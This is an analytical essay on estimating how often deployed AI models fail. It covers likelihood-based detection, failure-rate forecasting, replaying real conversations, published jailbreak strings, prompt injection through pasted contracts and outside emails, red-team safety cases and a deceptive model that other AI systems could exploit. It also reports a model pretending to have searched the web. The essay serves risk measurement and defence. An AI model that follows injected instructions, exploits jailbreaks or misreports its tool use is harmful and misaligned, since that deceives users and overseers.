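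Part of the explanation is that the probability of a kind of image is the density added up over every image of that kind, so a kind with a high density can still have a low probability if it contains very few images. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, though its probability is only about 10^-222. That sequence is about 10^70 times more likely than any particular sequence with 600 heads, but so many sequences have roughly 600 heads that nearly every run produces one of them.

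The sequences that nearly every run produces are called the typical set. This suggests rejecting inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tried this on small batches of images and found cases where it could not work. For one model trained on photographs of celebrities, the likelihoods of CIFAR images were closer to the expected value than those of new celebrity photographs, so any cutoff that rejected the CIFAR images would also have rejected the new celebrity photographs.

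Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes three explanations: high-density regions can lie outside the typical set, the models estimate density badly, or low-level features shared by many kinds of image dominate the likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists further repairs, such as comparing two likelihoods or correcting for image complexity, but criticizes each for reducing the evidence to one or a few numbers. The problem may be much smaller for simpler data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why it seldom appears in tables of measurements.

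A classifier's own features can also be unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its internal features could be used to identify dogs as unfamiliar. A randomly chosen dog was scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar image only 53.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats.

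For language models, *Trust The Typical* (2026) proposes learning what safe use looks like from examples and treating departures from it as suspect. It argues that jailbreaks must lie outside the distribution of ordinary text because they have to deviate from natural language. Many do, but plain requests in everyday words also sometimes get harmful replies, and a test for unusual text would let those requests through. Such a test would also give no weight to an unusual text that has become popular.

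Generative models can still help if developers sample from them instead of relying on the likelihood of single texts. A developer could have a simulated user write a million messages and count how many contain a contract. The fraction that do estimates the total probability of all such messages, which the likelihood of one message cannot provide.

### The operational profile

Long before neural networks, software engineers had to account for users supplying some inputs more often than others. They call the probabilities of these inputs an operational profile, a concept that Zhao and colleagues take from work by Musa in 1993. A fault in a menu that everyone opens makes a program less reliable than the same fault in a menu that nobody uses.

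Zhao and colleagues applied this to image classifiers. They divide the space of inputs into m small cells and combine them as follows:

λ = Σ Op_i · λ_i, with i running from 1 to m

Here Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λ_i is the chance that the network misclassifies an input from that cell, and λ is the overall failure rate. If each cell is a pseudo-input, Op_i corresponds to P(α | deploy) in Hubinger's formula and λ_i to P(C | α, deploy). Zhao and colleagues sum the products over all cells, whereas Hubinger takes the largest.

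They estimate Op_i by placing a small smooth bump over every data point and adding the bumps together, so that cells near many data points get a high probability. They estimate λ_i by testing random inputs within the cell. Each cell has to be small enough that all its inputs share the same correct label. In the simplest test, the inputs were points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. For images, they first compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most probable cells.

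| Data | Error on an ordinary test set | Average over cells, unweighted | Average weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting raised the estimate for the square by almost two thirds, because the network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where many of the points lie. It cut the estimate for MNIST by two thirds, which means the fragile cells were mostly uncommon. It hardly changed the estimate for CIFAR-10.

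The result for the square also looks too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample from the operational profile. If so, the ordinary test error already estimates λ, and it is nearly four times as high as their figure. One possible reason is that they take the network's own majority answer as correct in cells that contain no data, so an empty cell in which the network is always wrong counts as perfect. They acknowledge this weakness, which is serious for rare failures because rare inputs are the most likely to fall in empty cells.

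Their 97.5% upper bound for the square is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This bound matches their formula only if the column they label as variance contains standard deviations. If the column contains variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For large problems, the team suggests testing the most common cells until they cover, say, 99% of the probability, and assuming that the network always fails on the rest. This assumption is safe but adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the tested cells would have to cover at least 99.9999% of future inputs.

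### When a weight is wrong by a factor of ten

Because λ is a sum of products, a tenfold error in one weight causes a tenfold error in its term. In the earlier example, the developers expected one query in 10,000 to include a contract with hidden instructions, and the model follows such instructions one time in a hundred. They also expected dates after 2030 to cause 300 failures in a billion queries. Suppose the two kinds of failure don't overlap and the estimate for contracts is wrong.

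| True share of contracts | Failures from contracts | Failures from dates | Total in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 1 in 10,000 (the estimate) | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 10,300 |

The total rises eightfold if contracts are more common than expected and falls by only about two thirds if they are rarer, though the dates then become the more urgent problem. Only the weights of uncommon kinds of input can be underestimated by this much, since a kind estimated at 30% of the traffic cannot make up 300% of it.

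More testing improves the estimate of only one of the two factors. If the developers run 10,000 such contracts through the model and see about 100 failures, they know the failure rate to within about 10% of its value. But the tests don't measure how often people will paste such a contract.

For a failure that must never happen, the effect of underestimating the probability of adversarial inputs depends on how many failures the developers expected. If they expected 0.01 failures and their estimate was ten times too low, the true expected number is 0.1, and the chance of at least one failure is about 10% rather than 1%. If they expected one failure, the estimated chance of at least one was already 63%, and with the same error the true chance is close to 100%.

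### Forecasting the most dangerous query

Even a representative sample of queries may be too small to contain the most dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues tried to predict how dangerous those would be, starting from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that seems harmless when the model answers it once may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, and developers can measure that probability before any failure occurs in ordinary testing.

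For each test query with elicitation probability p, they compute the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They then rank the queries and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a and b are fitted constants. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods, predicts a straight line at the highest scores for many distributions. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in 10,000 or 100,000 would exceed.

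Suppose 1,000 test queries give the first two rows below. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to ψ, which here shrinks the exponent of p by a third, from 6 to 4. The last two rows continue this pattern.

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^-6 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^-4 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
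| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 test queries would be likely to cause a failure, but a deployment with 100,000 similar queries would probably include one that causes a failure about once in 60 tries. The forecast also depends on how many queries of this kind the developers expect. If they expect 10,000 and receive 100,000, the worst one will be about eight times as likely to cause a failure as they predicted.

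In the main experiment, a language model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The team sampled between 100 and 1,000 of them as a test set and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and versions of both without safety training. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of any harmful reply. They made their forecasts by fitting a line to the top ten test queries, and compared this method with fitting a log-normal distribution to all of them.

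The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

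An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. A developer could therefore expect most of these forecasts to be roughly right, but could not tell which ones were far off.

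The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The line through the top ten gave underestimates 34% of the time, and the log-normal did so 72% of the time. The log-normal's shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, which carry little information about the few most dangerous ones.

The method also worked when the team sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of using a fixed sentence. It predicted correctly 75% of the time whether some query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. In another experiment, the team used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power and varied the instructions a business gives its chatbot. The method's average error in predicting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal. When no instructions in the test set had led the model to choose the bad action,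 which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the log-normal.

All these results assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the experiments they did, because the same program generated both. If real users ask about a topic in ways that the program never would, the line is fitted to the wrong queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that attackers do not adapt to the model. The largest deployment they simulated had 500,000 queries, many of them repeats, and they expect the method to extend to billions. That would mean continuing a line fitted to ten points across several more powers of ten, where nobody has yet checked it.

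### Repeated answers and reworded questions

Angell and colleagues measured actual harmful replies instead of a fixed sentence, which makes their results closer to what users would see. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the team's harmful requests on one try, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%. With few tries per request, Llama gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 tries the order reversed. Which model is safer by this measure therefore depends on how often people repeat a request in deployment.

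The wording of a request matters even more. The team had another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without attempting a jailbreak. For one request, which asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10^-12 with the original wording and 0.0015 with the most dangerous rewording, about 300 million times higher. The smaller estimate is far too low to check by ordinary sampling, so the true ratio could be quite different, but large shifts appeared across many requests.

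Pseudo-inputs are harder to choose because failure rates depend on wording. "A request for ways to belittle someone because of their gender" is easy to count in a log, but its failure rate depends on the words people use. If all 25 rewordings were equally common and only the worst one, with a failure rate of 0.0015, had any noticeable risk, the average failure rate would be 0.0015 / 25, or 6 × 10^-5. If most people used the worst wording, the average would be close to 0.0015. A developer who tests a single wording could be wrong by far more than a factor of 25.

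Averaging over many wordings gives a more stable picture. Let Q(x) be the probability of a harmful reply to query x. If n queries come independently from one distribution, the chance that at least one has a risk above τ is

1 − P(Q(x) ≤ τ)^n.

Angell and colleagues estimated P(Q(x) ≤ τ) from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and used that estimate to predict the risk among the other 70%. They report that the predictions were reliable at several thresholds.

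The test was probably easier than a real deployment. The team describes splitting the rewordings at random, which would put versions of almost every request in both groups. Most of the "unseen" queries would then be new wordings of requests the estimate already covered. Holding back whole requests or whole topics would make the test harder.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour by having it respond to the openings of old conversations, and has compared these forecasts with how its models behaved in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. OpenAI improved its simulation after the model's release but finalised the forecasts before looking at the results. It also applied the method to earlier releases in the GPT-5 series.

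OpenAI also compared typical inputs, the replayed conversations, with a more adversarial set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models fail. The team looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which no model produced in response to those prompts.

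The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Pretending to search the web while using the browser as a calculator | not listed | 1.7 | 35.2 |

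Forecasts mostly fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Across all the rates for GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay as it was for GPT-5.2. Many rates hardly changed, so that assumption was often nearly right, and the simulation has errors of its own. The simulation was more accurate than the assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it would still help a developer who wants warning of large changes.

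The worst forecast, for the calculator trick, was 21 times too low. To find out why, the team replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment and compared the results with those from the older conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as tools that responded differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, due to changes in the conversations themselves, so the older conversations were still good data for forecasting these behaviours.

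This is the best evidence that developers can estimate deployment weights well enough to use, but it covers fairly common failures over one change of model. The data exclude business accounts, programs that call the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file, so a contract uploaded as a file would not appear. Failure rates also varied considerably while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between models. The team concluded that the most recent conversations might give better forecasts than a long history, but the model's instructions changed during that time, which makes the comparison uncertain.

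Replayed conversations also look less like tests than conventional evaluations do. When asked to judge, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real ones. In each of six groups of conventional evaluations, it classified at least 98.9% that way.

Replaying is harder when the model works with files and programs, because the simulation has to reproduce their responses. In a study of coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, another language model simulated the tools' responses. A judge that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses.

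### Public logs and the rarest failures

Researchers outside the company cannot see its logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in real use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average forecast was within a factor of about three of the real rate, even though the conversations were two to three years old.

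Errors differed greatly between kinds of behaviour, which the average does not show. Six behaviours were closely tied to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about having used a tool, and their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the rest. Two thirds of the conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so they include few of the situations in which such failures arise. An old log can give good weights for requests that people have always made but almost no information about new uses.

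More data would help with rare failures, but slowly. OpenAI checked about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. It calculated that this check could reliably find only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies. A slightly rarer kind could still occur more than 25,000 times in a billion replies.

The OpenAI team suggests sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. How much this helps depends on how well developers can pick those conversations. In a separate study, OpenAI used AI judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, and these were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its published rules for its models. If a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations were also twice as common in this group, developers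 would still need to replay about five million of these conversations to expect one failure. And if a new model can do something that no earlier model could, the old conversations may contain no requests for it.

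## When the inputs depend on the attacker and on the model

Logs, replays and simulated users reflect what people have done so far. Forecasts built on them, such as those by Jones and colleagues, assume that attackers do not adapt. But an attacker will look for any input that makes the model fail, however rarely anyone has sent it before.

### How a rare string becomes common

The meaningless string that makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions every time might have a probability of 10^-30 per query in ordinary typing. Developers who rely on that figure would expect 10^-21 failures in a billion queries. But if someone finds the string with a search program and posts it on a forum, people might copy it until it makes up one query in ten thousand. The model would then fail 100,000 times in a billion queries.

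The string is now 10^26 times more likely, far above any useful cap on the density ratio, although the other 99.99% of queries have not changed.

A longer log would not have helped, because the string had never appeared in one. Fixing this string may not help much either, since the search program may find another. It makes more sense to estimate the chance that someone will find and publish any such string. Suppose the developers put that chance at 20% over the model's lifetime and expect publication about halfway through. The average share of queries that contain a working string is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 10^-4 = 10^-5, which gives 10,000 expected failures in a billion queries. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but that is far smaller than the factor of 10^26 error in the estimate based on ordinary typing.

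### Weighting attackers instead of strings

Developers can apply the same idea to everyone who uses the model by dividing users into kinds and adding up the risk from each:

R = Σ w_k · s_k(b_k), summed over kinds of user k

Here w_k is the share of sessions that come from users of kind k, b_k is their budget of time, money and computing power, and s_k is the chance that a session with that budget ends in a failure. A session covers everything one user does towards one goal. In Hubinger's terms, "a session with a user of kind k" is a pseudo-input.

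The figures below are invented.

| Kind of user | Share of sessions | Budget | Chance of a failure | Failures in a billion sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Nearly all | None | 10^-7 | 100 |
| People who paste published jailbreaks | 10^-3 | Minutes | 10^-3 | 1,000 |
| Persistent individuals | 10^-5 | A day | 0.05 | 500 |
| Skilled teams with search programs | 10^-8 | A month | 0.9 | 9 |

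The skilled teams cause the fewest failures directly, but they can greatly increase the number that others cause. If one team publishes an attack that works 90% of the time, people who paste jailbreaks will cause 900,000 failures instead of 1,000. Developers therefore have to estimate how likely each kind of attacker is to find a new attack and how likely they are to share it.

To estimate s_k, developers can treat a red team as a process that generates inputs, as the Alignment Research Center does. Attackers also generate inputs, so a red team that works as they do gives evidence about their chance of success. Suppose 20 testers each spend 30 days on a model and find no successful attack. By the rule of three, these 600 days of testing give 95% confidence that the chance of success is at most about 0.5% per person per day. If 10,000 people use the same methods for a day each after release,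 that limit still allows for about 50 successes.

Even this bound holds only if attackers use the same methods as the testers. Defences tested on a fixed set of attacks generally do much worse against attackers who adapt to them, so the red team must be free to adapt too.

The number of attackers is harder to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one kind of attack, nine security experts were asked how AI would change each factor. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

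How a company releases a model also affects how many people can attack it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds up expected harm over routes of attack and multiplies the total by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers and lower if only vetted customers have access. It can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model, because users can then remove its safeguards. These values are the team's own illustrations. Even the current level of harm is uncertain, since the estimate they use for the annual cost of cybercrime has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

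### From red-team effort to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only attempts that last more than two weeks. Their estimate of annual harm is

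R = a · H · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, H is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t.

Safeguards reduce the harm by making each attempt take longer. If a novice would make Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The red team measures E(r) by trying to get answers to a set of harmful requests in any order, using any jailbreak it can find or buy, while the developer records how many answers it obtains over time. The developer does not ban the red team's accounts during the test, but adds the time that a separate team needed to get around bans and identity checks.

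For example, suppose there are 100 attempts a year. Anyone who completes 300 requests has a 5% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. At ten requests a day, the 300 requests take 30 days with an unprotected assistant, and the red team's results suggest that safeguards add another 60 days. Without an assistant, the same progress takes 120 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
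|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 2 |

The protected assistant adds 0.15 expected successes a year, compared with 1.9 for the unprotected one. Clymer and colleagues call these added successes the uplift. Their printed formula for the case without an assistant uses the success curve of the unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, because under that formula a protected assistant could never have a positive uplift.

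The calculation treats attempts as independent, but one published jailbreak can help every novice at once. If it worked on every request, E(r) would fall almost to zero and expected successes would rise from 0.25 a year towards 2. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release and search the internet for new jailbreaks, and require the developer to fix the problem or restrict access within a month. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after such a jailbreak appeared, because novices needed time to use it.

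The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news. The safety case also depends on experts ruling out other sources of danger, including skilled attackers, and it does not work for harm that takes only a few days or a handful of requests. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model.

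### How training changes the inputs

Attackers choose inputs that work on a particular model, so the deployment distribution depends partly on how the developers trained that model. A commenter on Hubinger's essay pointed out that this makes the weighting formula circular. The adversary's proposals affect training, which affects the released model. Releasing that model affects which situations arise, and therefore how much weight each proposal deserves.

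The commenter wondered whether this process would ever reach a fixed point, where the weights match the inputs that the resulting model receives. Training against a situation might make it less likely to arise, so the adversary would stop proposing it. Training would then no longer suppress the situation, and it would become likely again.

Training mainly lowers a model's failure rate in a given situation. It changes how often the situation arises only if people respond to the model, as attackers do. Suppose attackers can target a chatbot through typed messages or uploaded files, and always use the weaker route. If the developers put all their training effort into one route, attacks succeed 0.1% of the time by that route and 10% of the time by the other. If they divide the same effort evenly, attacks succeed 1% of the time by either route. Developers who train only against last month's attacks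 will face a 10% success rate every month, because the attackers will have moved to the other route.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that change what they predict. If a bank rates a borrower as risky and charges a higher interest rate, for instance, the borrower becomes more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from releasing a model with parameters θ. A model θ_S is stable if it is the best model for the data that its own release produces:

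θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ L(θ, z) ], with z drawn from D(θ_S)

Here z is a data point and L is the loss. Retraining a stable model on the new data leaves it unchanged.

Suppose developers repeatedly release a model, collect the resulting data and train the best model for it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable point if

κ < γ/β.

The sensitivity κ limits how far the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The minimum curvature of the loss is γ, which must be positive, and β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most κβ/γ. If β/γ is 10 and κ is 0.05, the distance at least halves each round, so after ten rounds it has fallen by a factor of at least 1,000. If κ is 0.2, the factor κβ/γ is 2, and the bound no longer guarantees convergence.

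Attackers who always choose the weaker route violate this condition, because a tiny change in the model can switch every attack to the other route. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The model then alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0 as it is retrained.

The curvature condition is also unrealistic for neural networks. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys later results that relax it, for example by requiring the loss to curve upwards in the model's outputs instead of its parameters. These results still need some limit on how strongly the data respond to the model.

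### Why a stable model may not be a safe one

Developers want the model with the lowest loss on the data that its own release produces. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively optimal, and they proved that stable models are close to it when the data depend only weakly on which model is released. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the only stable model can be the worst one available.

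For example, suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and releasing the model always produces z = 0.75θ. The best model for a given z is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and brings it closer to 0. But the loss after release is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −θ²/4, which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst possible model. A failure rate that has stopped changing between releases is therefore weak evidence of safety.

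If attackers always send the most damaging input in an allowed set, a model's loss after release is its worst-case loss over that set. The performatively optimal model minimises this loss, as in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. In the example with two routes of attack, this means dividing the effort evenly between them.

Kehrenberg and colleagues equate adversarial training with gradual retraining that takes one small step each time the data change. Gradual retraining helps reduce the alternation between routes, because developers who check the attacks every day and shift a little effort towards the current one will keep their effort split almost evenly between the routes.

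The commenter on Hubinger's essay suggested asking what would happen if the company stopped training and released the model immediately. Each proposal then has a definite weight based on D(θ) for the current model, but the weights can still swing back and forth as training continues. The commenter reported that Hubinger preferred to avoid pseudo-inputs and check the model directly for a safe property.

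Other AI systems could make the inputs depend even more closely on the model. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger warned that a model that behaves well only because it lacks time or information could be especially hard to guard against if other AI systems can identify the situations in which it would become deceptive.

Suppose such a situation arises in one of every 10^12 ordinary inputs. An AI system with its own copy of the model that tests a million random inputs a second would take about 12 days on average to find one. At 1,000 queries a day through a company's website, the same search would take about 2.7 million years. A guided search could be far faster in either case, so developers have to consider an attacker's methods and access to the model as well as the time available.

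### Choosing between a constraint, attacker weights and a mixture

Consider a company assistant that handles staff requests, internal records and emails from outsiders. Attackers can write only the emails. If the developers know roughly how often attackers write but not how skilled they are, they can assume the worst for text that attackers control and use averages for the rest:

R = Σ w_c · [ (1 − a_c) · m_c + a_c · max over x in S_c of P(C | x) ], summed over channels c

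A channel is a way for text to reach the model, and w_c is its share of tasks. Attackers write a share a_c of the inputs in that channel and can choose any x in the set S_c. m_c is the average failure rate on inputs from everyone else. The formula in effect lets attackers search S_c without limit, so it overestimates the risk if they often fail to find the worst input.

Suppose staff requests make up 70% of tasks and cause a failure once in a million. Internal records make up 20% and cause a failure once in 100,000. Outside emails make up the other 10%. Ordinary emails cause a failure once in a million, but one email in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the most damaging email causes a failure half the time. The table shows the expected failures in a billion tasks.

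| Channel | Past logs, with no attacks | Mixture: attackers find the worst email | Attacker weights: one attack in 200 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff requests | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Internal records | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Outside emails | 100 | 5,100 | 150 |

If the developers have time to fix only one channel, they would choose the internal records based on past logs, but the emails based on the mixture. A worst-case search over all three channels might lead them to fix staff requests instead, because some bizarre request makes the model fail every time, even though no attacker can send it.

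Weighting by attacker skill improves the decision if the developers have good evidence about that skill. If only one attack in 200 works, fixing the records prevents 2,000 failures and fixing the emails prevents 150. Fixing the emails is better once more than about 19% of attacks work. The developers may be unable to tell whether the true rate is one in 200 or one in two. If it is one in 200, fixing the emails prevents 1,850 fewer failures than fixing the records. If it is one in two, fixing the records prevents 3,100 fewer than fixing the emails. They should therefore follow the mixture and fix the emails unless they are at least 63% sure that the attackers are weak.

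The company could also impose a hard constraint by replacing outside emails with a form that offers a limited set of choices, all of which the developers have tested. Software would reject everything else, so the company would not have to assume that attackers stay within the allowed set. But if 40% of the tasks that arrive by email do not fit the form, staff would have to do 40 million of every billion tasks by hand. If attackers can find the worst email, the form is worthwhile when a failure costs more than about 8,000 times as much as doing a task by hand. If only one attack in 200 works, that figure rises to about 270,000. For a failure that must never happen, the form is the better choice in both cases.

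Both the mixture and the constraint depend on knowing which text attackers control. For example, employees may paste an outside email into a request. If one staff request in 100,000 contained an attacker's text and the attack worked half the time, these requests would cause 3,500 failures in a billion tasks, more than the internal records do. The developers would then have to count staff requests as a channel that attackers partly control.
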